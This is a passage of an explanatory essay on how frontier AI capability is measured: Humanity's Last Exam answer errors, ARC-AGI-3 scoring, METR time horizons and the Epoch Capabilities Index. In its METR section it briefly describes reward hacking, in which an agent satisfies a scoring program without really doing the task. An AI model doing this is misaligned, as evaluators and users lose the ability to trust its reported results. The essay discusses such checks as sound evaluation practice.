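| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 50 | 51% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

In general, if *f* is the initial share of faulty questions and *a* is the share of sound questions that the model solves, the faulty share after filtering is *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)). The contributors are equally careful in every row, and only the model improves. A filter that works tolerably against weak models will therefore leave a test with many faulty questions when the models are strong.

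Careful review helps, but it has to improve along with the models. If reviewers catch 80% of the faulty questions and wrongly reject 5% of the sound ones, the faulty share in the second row falls from 21% to about 5%, but the share in the third row is still 18% after the same review.

For HLE, fewer than one attempt in five produced a question that passed the filter. If every attempt had been a separate question, an initial error rate of 3% would have been enough to make about 15% of the questions that passed faulty. Some attempts were probably revisions, since the organisers encouraged contributors to change a question when a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning. A contributor who keeps editing until every model fails may end up with an incorrect question rather than a harder one.

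### The audit of the chemistry and biology answers

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, checked HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used an AI agent that searches the scientific literature, along with independent specialists (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the errors to the rule that models had to fail each question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

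One question in Humanity's Last Exam asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer was oganesson. Oganesson is an artificial element whose few known atoms each decayed within a small fraction of a second. Theory suggests it would be solid at room temperature and would not behave much like a noble gas. The forum commenter Metacelsus, in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, used the question as an example of a "gotcha" instead of a deep question.

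Phan and colleagues replied with their own review of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. If one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, the figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. They argue that each question needs more than one reviewer, because in several cases one person knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. They add that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the given options, whereas outside reviewers looked for evidence that the answer was true in general.

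These points are reasonable and explain much of the gap between 18% and 30%. Their other argument, that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard to confirm in published work, is weaker. This may well be true, but an answer that only its author can confirm is a poor basis for marking a system wrong. The rule against searchable questions makes this worse, since a reviewer can't easily check a fact that a model can't look up.

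The organisers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole exam, after two audits of 200 questions each with corrections in between. If all the disputed answer keys are wrong, the highest score possible from correct answers is about 85%, and Claude Opus 5.5's 61.4% would mean that it solves nearly three quarters of the questions with correct keys. Live Science's figure of around 90% for human experts in their own fields is hard to reconcile with that disagreement rate.

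FutureHouse and the organisers have both tried to repair the test. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of the chemistry and biology questions. The organisers offered rewards for reported errors and plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for use once models reach the highest score the errors allow.

### ARC-AGI and tasks that people find easy

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, took nearly the opposite approach and looked for tasks that ordinary people can solve without special knowledge but machines cannot. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, wants to measure what it calls the "residual gap" between current AI and a system that could learn any skill as efficiently as a person. ARC-AGI-2 made the original's coloured-grid puzzles harder. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced them with games.

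According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions at each step. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, so it has to try things, work out what the shapes are and how they behave, guess what counts as winning, and then use that knowledge on harder levels of the same game.

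To get a full score, an AI must solve a game in no more actions than a person needs. ARC Prize counts actions because it defines intelligence as the rate at which a player turns information from the environment into a working strategy. The Decoder reported at the launch that the score on a level is the ratio of the human's number of actions to the AI's, squared. If a person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. The score on each level is capped at 100%, so an AI that needs only 5 actions gets the same score as one that needs 10.

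ARC Prize at first took its human baseline from the second-best of ten first-time players. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, it explains that this rewarded luck, because on at least one level an early blind choice could rule out the shortest solution. ARC Prize now uses the median among players who completed the level, so the comparison is with a typical successful player rather than a typical person.

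At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the best AI. AI scores have risen very fast since then. With the standard connecting software, a model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. A provider adapter also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The July result in the table comes from Zeng and colleagues, the September results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

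| Model | Reported | Standard software | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize keeps the standard software because this treats all companies' models alike, and because it thinks a truly general AI should manage with it. The rule is sensible for comparing models with each other but odd for comparing them with people, because the software discards a model's reasoning after every move, while the human players could remember theirs.

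With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The organization had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even after they learned to solve the games.

Contest entries now solve most of the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles too. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the winning score in the 2025 contest as 24%. Faisal reports that in the 2026 contest, four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%. Entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so they can't use the largest commercial models. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with a compressed open model on four graphics processors, and attributes the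 result to the combination of many small design choices.

ARC-AGI was good at detecting something that AI systems lacked, but its design lets it measure little beyond the human range. People can solve every game, and a system earns no credit for beating them, so the score stops rising at about the point where the system matches them. The action counts can still measure differences above that point, and they show GPT-6 Astra well ahead of the median player, but only on games that people can already solve. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

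### DiceBench

DiceBench is a small proposal for a test that people can't pass. The system is given a short video of a rolling die, cut just before the die comes to rest, and has to predict which face will land on top. Physics largely determines the outcome by then, but people can't reliably predict it by eye. The test maker doesn't need to predict it either, because the rest of the recording shows the answer. This avoids the expert disagreements over correct answers found in HLE.

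A small set of videos provides very little evidence about current systems. Guessing gives an average score of 16.7%. With 100 videos, the standard error of that score is 3.7 points, so a system would need about 24% to clearly beat guessing. With ten videos, it would need 40%. Comparing systems is even harder, since scores of 25% and 35% on 100 different videos each would be only about 1.5 standard errors apart.

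Nobody knows the highest possible score either. A blurred frame may not contain enough detail to determine how the die will land, and a tiny difference in spin can change the result. If the best systems levelled off at 60%, it would be unclear whether they had reached the limit of their ability or the limit of what can be predicted from the video. A system could also become excellent at predicting dice without getting better at anything else. The useful part of the proposal is how it produces answers, because a test maker can hide the end of any recorded process and use it as the answer, whether or not people can predict it.

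### Obscurity, endurance and useful ability

Critics charge that tests like these measure how obscure a system's knowledge is, or how long it can keep going, rather than anything people need. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that researchers often report a score on mathematics problems as if it were mathematical ability. Users care whether a system can do their taxes or teach their children, not how it scores on a particular list of problems. Small changes that should make no difference, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, can shift scores drastically.

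The criticism that HLE tests obscure knowledge is partly right. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) opens with questions about a hummingbird's tendons, an inscription in ancient Palmyrene script and the closed syllables of Biblical Hebrew. Few jobs depend on any of these. But a large share of the exam is mathematics, which was meant to test reasoning that carries over to other fields. A total score doesn't show whether a model gained its points through such reasoning or through recall of isolated facts.

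ARC-AGI avoids obscure knowledge, but its scores have both understated and overstated general ability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored under 8% on ARC-AGI-3 after it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes much of the low score to settings that made the model lose its earlier reasoning. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official software, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's. Faisal reports that a very small model, with 76 million parameters and trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, more than the best contest entry of 2025 scored on the private puzzles. A specialised program can evidently do quite well on such puzzles with little general ability.

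Developers also prepare for well-known tests. The Decoder described ARC as "an optimization target" and said that laboratories tune their systems to its logic. Training on one kind of puzzle may teach a system something general, but its score on those puzzles will tend to rise faster than its ability on other tasks.

Kearns suggests combining many imperfect tests so that their separate errors cancel. This should work for accidents like a wrong answer key in one test or a badly worded question in another, but it won't remove a fault that the tests share. If most hard exams favour facts that are rare and easy to mark, an average over twenty of them will favour such facts too.

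Contrived tasks have an advantage over useful ones because they can be new. Training data contains many descriptions of everyday office work and standard programming problems, so a system may do well on such tasks from memory. ARC Prize's designers build each game by hand and give no instructions, so a player has to learn on the spot. That ability is worth testing even if the game has no practical use.

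Hard tests also reveal faults that easier ones miss. Phan and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each HLE answer. A well-calibrated model is right about half the time when it states 50% confidence. GPT-4o was right on fewer than 3% of the questions, and its calibration error was 89%, so it was usually almost certain of its wrong answers. GPT-5 still had an error of 50%. This matters to anyone who relies on a model for medical or legal questions, even if HLE's own questions don't interest them. The low ARC-AGI-3 scores were similarly useful because they led OpenAI to show how much worse an agent performs when it forgets its own reasoning, which matters in any long task.

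Both tests' creators claim less for them than the names suggest. Phan and colleagues write that a high HLE score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not alone show that a system can do research autonomously. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call the model a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals that most real problems lack.

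## Difficulty measured in human working time

METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI progress in hours of human work, whereas Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI give percentage scores. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and works out the human working time at which a system succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced this figure as the 50% time horizon.

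The measure came from an observation about AI agents, which are systems that use tools and take many steps on their own. According to METR's 2025 summary of the paper, agents often seem to have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. If so, the time a task takes a person should be a good guide to how hard it is for an agent. On METR's tasks, that time strongly predicted whether agents succeeded.

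### From working times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the time people need for each task. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to unusually slow people than the ordinary average does. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task, whereas the ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes.

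Each AI agent then makes six independent attempts at every task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the scoring program without really doing the task. METR now has a human time *t* for each task and a record of successes and failures for each agent, and it fits a logistic curve to them:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* · log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success. The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 when *p* is 50% and about 1.39 when *p* is 80%. Each time the human time doubles, the log-odds fall by *b*. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* that makes the right side zero, which is 2^(*a*/*b*). With *t* in minutes, an agent with *a* = 4.2 and *b* = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 128 minutes. Its 80% horizon, where the right side equals 1.39, is about 26 minutes.

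METR reports both figures but no 99% horizon. That would require many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an AI can work without help. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Even when an agent's overall chance of success is 50% at a given task length, its chance can vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

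METR also cautions that its human times are for people new to the project. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker. The tasks are tidier than most paid work, and agents do worse on messier tasks.

METR's first set had 170 tasks, on which the horizon of the leading systems doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced it with a set of 228 tasks. Re-estimating the same models on the new set gave different horizons:

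| Model | First set | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval (1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 min |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |

One model's estimated horizon fell by more than half and another's rose 55%, though the models themselves had not changed. Most of the new estimates lie within the old intervals, so some of this is noise. But estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer ones mostly rose, which made progress look faster and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A horizon therefore always depends on the tasks used to measure it, and METR expects horizons across all economically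 valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

### Beyond the longest task

METR can estimate a horizon well when it has both tasks that the agent mostly solves and tasks that it mostly fails. If the agent still solves most of the longest tasks, the 50% point is beyond the data, and its estimated position depends heavily on the slope *b*.

Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of 16-hour tasks and no task in the set is longer. Its log-odds of success at 16 hours are 1.39. If the log-odds fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, they reach zero after 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.31 doublings, which puts the 50% horizon at 16 × 2^2.31, or about 79 hours. If they fall by 0.4 per doubling, it takes 3.47 doublings and the horizon is about 177 hours.

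| Human time of task | Success with slope 0.6 | Success with slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 95% |
| 4 hours | 93% | 90% |
| 16 hours | 80% | 80% |
| 64 hours | 55% | 64% |
| 256 hours | 27% | 45% |

Below 16 hours the two curves are never much more than three percentage points apart, although one horizon is more than twice the other. A success rate near 87% on 31 tasks has a standard error of about six points, so a test with that many long tasks could hardly show which slope is right.

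The logistic shape is an assumption too. If every hour of work carried the same independent risk of a fatal mistake, as with the chains of steps discussed earlier, a system that solved 80% of 16-hour tasks would solve 50% of tasks that take about 50 hours.

METR originally fitted a separate slope for each system. Alexander Barry, in work for METR, tried giving all systems the same slope, and Nguyen and Fithian found that this predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures. A shared slope helps because weaker systems have plenty of successes and failures from which to estimate it. But the strongest system's estimated horizon then relies on the assumption that its success rate falls with task length in the same way as its predecessors' did.

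### How the first tasks ran out

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original horizons had taken people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. The times for the other 26 were estimates.

Timing people on long tasks takes a lot of skilled labour. If the tasks averaged 16 hours, four attempts at each of 31 tasks would take almost 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one professional. If they averaged 40 hours, the total would be nearly 5,000. Some attempts would yield no usable completion time, because people sometimes fail long tasks.

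METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR computes such intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs and refitting the curve. When a system fails few tasks, including one more or one fewer of those failed tasks in a sample can change the horizon substantially. The top of this interval is more than 12 times the bottom. That is between three and four doublings, or over a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

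In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought the results clearly showed rapid progress, but did not take the 12-hour figure literally. Of the 19 software engineering tasks in the set that were estimated to take humans more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. In January, Cotra had expected the longest time horizon of any model to be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By March, Cotra had joined METR and guessed that it would be over 100 hours if anyone could measure it, but doubted that METR could produce new tasks quickly enough to measure it.

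In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a measured horizon of 16 hours or more, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The earlier example shows why. With a slope of 0.6, doubling a system's horizon from 80 to 160 hours would raise its success rate on 16-hour tasks only from 80% to 88%, a difference of two or three successes on 31 such tasks. Although a horizon in hours has no maximum score, the measure had become saturated because the tasks had a maximum length.

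### The November 2026 update

In November 2026, METR published new results with a longer set of tasks, TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the new tasks are estimated to take people much longer than the originals. Citing The Information, it adds that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

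These figures fit the earlier ones reasonably well. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the 131 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave since 2023 and the 89 days it gave since 2024. If the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have been about 46 hours in September, when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra. But the interval around the 12-hour estimate was so wide that almost any figure between 20 and 250 hours would also have been consistent with it.

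The main uncertainty is in the human times, which in TH2 are mostly estimates. Errors in these estimates therefore matter as much as errors by the AI systems. If every human time were estimated at twice its true value, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, and the leading system would be about one doubling, or 3.6 months, behind where it appeared to be. METR acknowledges this uncertainty, and also that it has only a few tasks that call for judgement and whose results no program can check.

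The rate of growth is less sensitive to errors in the times, because an error that multiplies them all by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. Only an error that varies with the length of the task can affect it. Suppose the times are right for one-hour tasks but twice too high for 40-hour tasks. If the measured horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would rise from one hour to 40 in about 19 months. The true horizon would rise from one hour to 20 in the same period, so the true doubling time would be about 4.4 months, which is still very fast.

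*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports similar results. METR's calculation treats each human time as exactly known, even if only a few people finished the task. Carrying the uncertainty in these times through to the final results made the intervals around the horizons 14% wider. A systematic error in the times as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

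METR averages only successful attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert. If two people finish a task in 10 hours and two others give up after 20, METR records 10 hours. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the time horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

Another bias could affect the trend itself, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for it. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, whose quick work would make those tasks look too short. The measured horizons of recent systems would then be too low compared with those of earlier ones, and true growth would be faster than METR's chart shows.

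### Whether a tenfold increase always means the same

Even if human times were measured perfectly, a tenfold increase in the horizon could reflect different amounts of improvement at different points on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian examined this in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of its human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this linear relationship with a flexible curve and used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate task difficulty and test-taker ability together.

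In their main model, the log-odds that system *j* solves task *i* are α_j − βθ_i, where α_j reflects the system's ability, θ_i is the task's difficulty for AI, and β is the same for all systems. The difficulty is *f*(log₂ *t*), which is the average difficulty of tasks that take humans time *t*, plus random differences between tasks and between families of similar tasks. METR's straight line is the special case in which *f* is linear and the random differences are zero.

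The estimated *f* is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI systems than a 3-minute one. A system could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon with a fairly small improvement, but going from 30 minutes to five hours took a much larger one. The two increases look the same on METR's chart because its scale is logarithmic.

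To test their models, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted them to about four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. The models predicted better than the straight line with a shared slope on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of the revised horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, however, the different models gave nearly the same horizons, so the flat stretch mostly changes earlier horizons and has little effect on recent ones.

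They also found that repeated attempts provide less evidence than one might expect. A system's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A system that solves a task once will usually solve it again, so adding tasks provides more evidence than adding runs.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis takes the human times as given and tests only how well they predict what AI systems can do. These times include values set by an expert for the 29% of tasks (about 66) where METR had no valid measurement. The times predict AI performance well overall on METR's software tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian cite other work that found only a weak relationship between human time and AI performance for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In those areas, a horizon in hours might mean very little.

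Their warning about longer tasks applies to TH2. The tasks they analysed took people up to 30 hours, and they saw no particular reason for the nearly straight relationship to continue beyond that. If the curve is flat between 40 and 400 hours, a slight improvement could increase the horizon tenfold, but if the curve becomes steep, a large improvement might barely change it and progress would seem to have stalled.

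Cotra gives a reason to expect a flat stretch. Debugging one failing test may take an hour, and several people can't usefully share it because each step depends on what the previous one revealed. A month-long project is much easier to divide. Cotra suggests that most large software projects may be "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some managing and others doing the pieces.

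AI agents had by then written a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform. Such projects would have taken a person working alone weeks or months, far more than the measured horizon of about 12 hours. But both were unusually well specified, and Cotra doubts that most large projects can be divided so neatly. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that people could finish without understanding the whole might itself take two months. The argument makes a flat stretch plausible for some kinds of software, but the steeper alternative remains possible where an early mistake can ruin months of later work.

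### Tasks that no person could finish

METR can calculate a task's human time only if at least one person finishes it. ErnestScribbler points out that METR's data already include tasks that nobody completed successfully, for which METR used a rough estimate. If four experts each give up after 20 hours, the task presumably takes such people more than 20 hours. It might take them 25, or they might never solve it.

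People fail some tasks only because the work takes too long. Someone adding up a billion numbers by hand, at five seconds each and without sleep, would need nearly 160 years. That time is easy to calculate, but it is no measure of difficulty for a computer, which could finish almost at once. METR avoids such cases by requiring that nobody can trivially split a task into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

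An open problem in mathematics may be a truly long task by this standard. Cotra mentions a mathematician who struggles with a hard conjecture for a year before making a breakthrough. But that task counts as a year long only because the mathematician succeeded. While a problem is open, nobody knows whether people need another month or another century. If an AI system solves it first, people may never find out how long they would have taken, and anyone who reads the AI's solution can no longer make a fair attempt.

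More time doesn't help people with some other tasks, such as predicting the die rolls in DiceBench. A person who can't predict a roll after a minute is unlikely to do better after a week. The human time for such a task is infinite or undefined, so it can't be used in METR's formula, even if an AI system solves the task every time.

A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring the calendar time a large team would need, instead of one person's working time. This deals well with divisible work, since a thousand people could finish a thousand one-hour problems in an hour. A team can also combine expertise that no single person has, so it could finish some tasks that no one could finish alone. But like one person's working time, the team's calendar time is undefined for tasks it can't finish.

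Even if people could in principle finish every task, the trend would soon make it impractical to time them. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, by about May 2028 and 80,000 hours, a 40-year career, by the end of 2029. These dates only extend the trend and are not a forecast, but at that rate METR has little time to extend the measure with real human data. An 80,000-hour horizon would have to be estimated or extrapolated, since nobody could wait for people to finish the tasks.

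Researchers could still compare the systems without using hours. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their ability estimates α_j on a suitably adjusted scale, the result matched METR's chart almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected time horizons did. They suggest that METR may inadvertently have been measuring this ability. Researchers can estimate it from successes and failures alone, so they could include tasks that no person has finished, as long as some AI systems solve them and others don't.

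## Ability scales fitted across many tests

Nguyen and Fithian estimate AI systems' abilities using item response theory, which psychologists also use to compare people who took different exams. The method can put an old, saturated test and a new, very hard one on the same scale, even if few systems took both. The calculation uses no human baseline, so the scale is not capped at human level.

### Linking two tests

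In the simplest version of the theory, the probability P that a test-taker solves an item depends only on the difference between the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A test-taker's chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 98.2% when it is four units higher. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

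Suppose all items within a test are equally hard and we have only four scores. System A scored 50% on test 1. System B scored 98.2% on test 1 and 27% on test 2. System C scored 50% on test 2. The zero point is arbitrary, so we can set the difficulty of test 1 at 0, which gives A an ability of 0 and B an ability of 4. B's 27% on test 2 puts test 2 one unit above B, at 5, and C's 50% puts C at 5 as well.

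| | Test 1 (difficulty 0) | Test 2 (difficulty 5) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 0.7% (predicted) | 0 |
| System B | 98.2% | 27% | 4 |
| System C | 99.3% (predicted) | 50% | 5 |

A and C never took the same test, but B took both of their tests, so we can place C five units above A. Test 1 alone would barely separate B from C. If it had 500 items, C would get five or six more right than B, a gap of about 1.6 standard errors. On the second test, with the same number of items, the gap would be nearly eight standard errors.

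The weak part of this chain is B's score of 98.2%. If 1% of the items on test 1 have a wrong answer key, B solves 99.2% of the items with correct keys, which puts its ability at 4.8 and moves both test 2 and system C up to 5.8. For a score near 50%, an error of one percentage point would shift the ability by only 0.04 units. Linking two tests well therefore requires systems that score near the middle on both, and such systems exist only if the tests are fairly close in difficulty.

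### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this approach to combine many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They work with each model's average score on a benchmark, because results for single items are often unavailable, and they add a slope to the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

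Here σ is the same S-shaped function as before, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A benchmark whose items range from easy to very hard has a low slope, because scores on it rise gradually as models improve.

The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests and others from outside sources, which did not always test models in the same way. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer benchmark results. They then fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The fit did not use release dates or computing power.

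The scores determine only relative positions. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. One of the original units is worth about 24 ECI points.

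Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169. A model's score can move after its release as new results come in or the method changes. Jaeho Lee had earlier given Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, so differences of two or three points between models mean little.

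Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian fit, which produces a probability distribution for each model's capability. It made the change to get better-justified uncertainty and to compare models directly, according to Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026). Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Fable 5.1. Among models stronger than GPT-4, the change moved scores by only about one point on average. Other organisations have also adopted the idea, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes an "OpenAI ECI" among its measures of research output.

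The original fit predicted scores quite well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Its capability estimates also tracked METR's time horizons closely (R² = 0.85), although Ho and colleagues fitted the model without data on how long tasks take humans.

### The acceleration since 2024

An index that covers several generations of models can show whether progress is speeding up. Ho and colleagues looked for a date at which two straight lines, one before it and one after, fitted the best models' scores better than a single line. They found a break in April 2024. Scores rose by 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 after it. The later rate is 1.95 times the earlier one, just under the twofold threshold they had set for calling a change an acceleration.

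On simulated data with steady progress, the method also falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, so the acceleration it found in the real data was weak evidence on its own. Epoch AI later found a 90% acceleration at the same date and pointed to a similar acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons in October 2024. The two measures cover many of the same models, so they are not fully independent, but they use different tasks and methods.

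The evidence has since become stronger. In an analysis of data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to record-setting reasoning models and another to record-setting non-reasoning models. The reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6. Early scores are imprecise. GPT-4's score of 126, for example, has a 90% interval from 121 to 130. Drawing a line from either end of that interval to GPT-4.5, the last model in the non-reasoning group, gives roughly 4 to 9 points a year, still well below 14.

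The 6-point figure is not quite the whole field's earlier pace, because it includes models such as GPT-4.5, which came out when reasoning models were already ahead. Progress at the frontier got faster during 2024, but the exact ratio depends on how the analyst divides the models.

Fable 5.2 may be the start of a further speed-up. The reasoning trend predicted a score of about 168 for the model's release date, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. The model scored at the upper edge of that interval, about five months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point. The scoring method had also changed in the meantime.

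### Human experts on the same scale

A capability of 2.65 means nothing to most readers. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which studies AI for policymakers, tried to make such numbers easier to interpret by adding groups of people to the data as if they were models. It took their scores from published human baselines and refitted the scale:

| People or model | Position on the refitted scale |
|---|---|
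| Top performers | 4.53 |
| Domain experts as a committee | 2.97 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Single domain experts | 2.54 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 |
| Average people | 0.55 |

GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, ranked above the single experts and just below the committee. Fable 5.2 is 24 ECI points above GPT-5, or about one unit, which would put it near 3.8. On this rough conversion, it is well above the committee but still below the top performers. The Lab forecast that models would reach the top level in October 2027.

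This ranking depends on removing 8 of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38 included, average people ranked above the experts. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which used to be very hard for AI systems. The fit estimates difficulty from AI systems' failures, so it rated these tests as hard and gave people a lot of credit for passing them. Experts had mostly taken science exams, where they scored lower. When the Lab guessed some of the missing scores, most expert groups moved back above the average, though average people still ranked too high.

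Dropping the common-sense tests puts people back in a sensible order, but it also removes many of the tasks on which ordinary people beat AI. The claim that models have passed a certain kind of person therefore holds only for the technical tests that remain.

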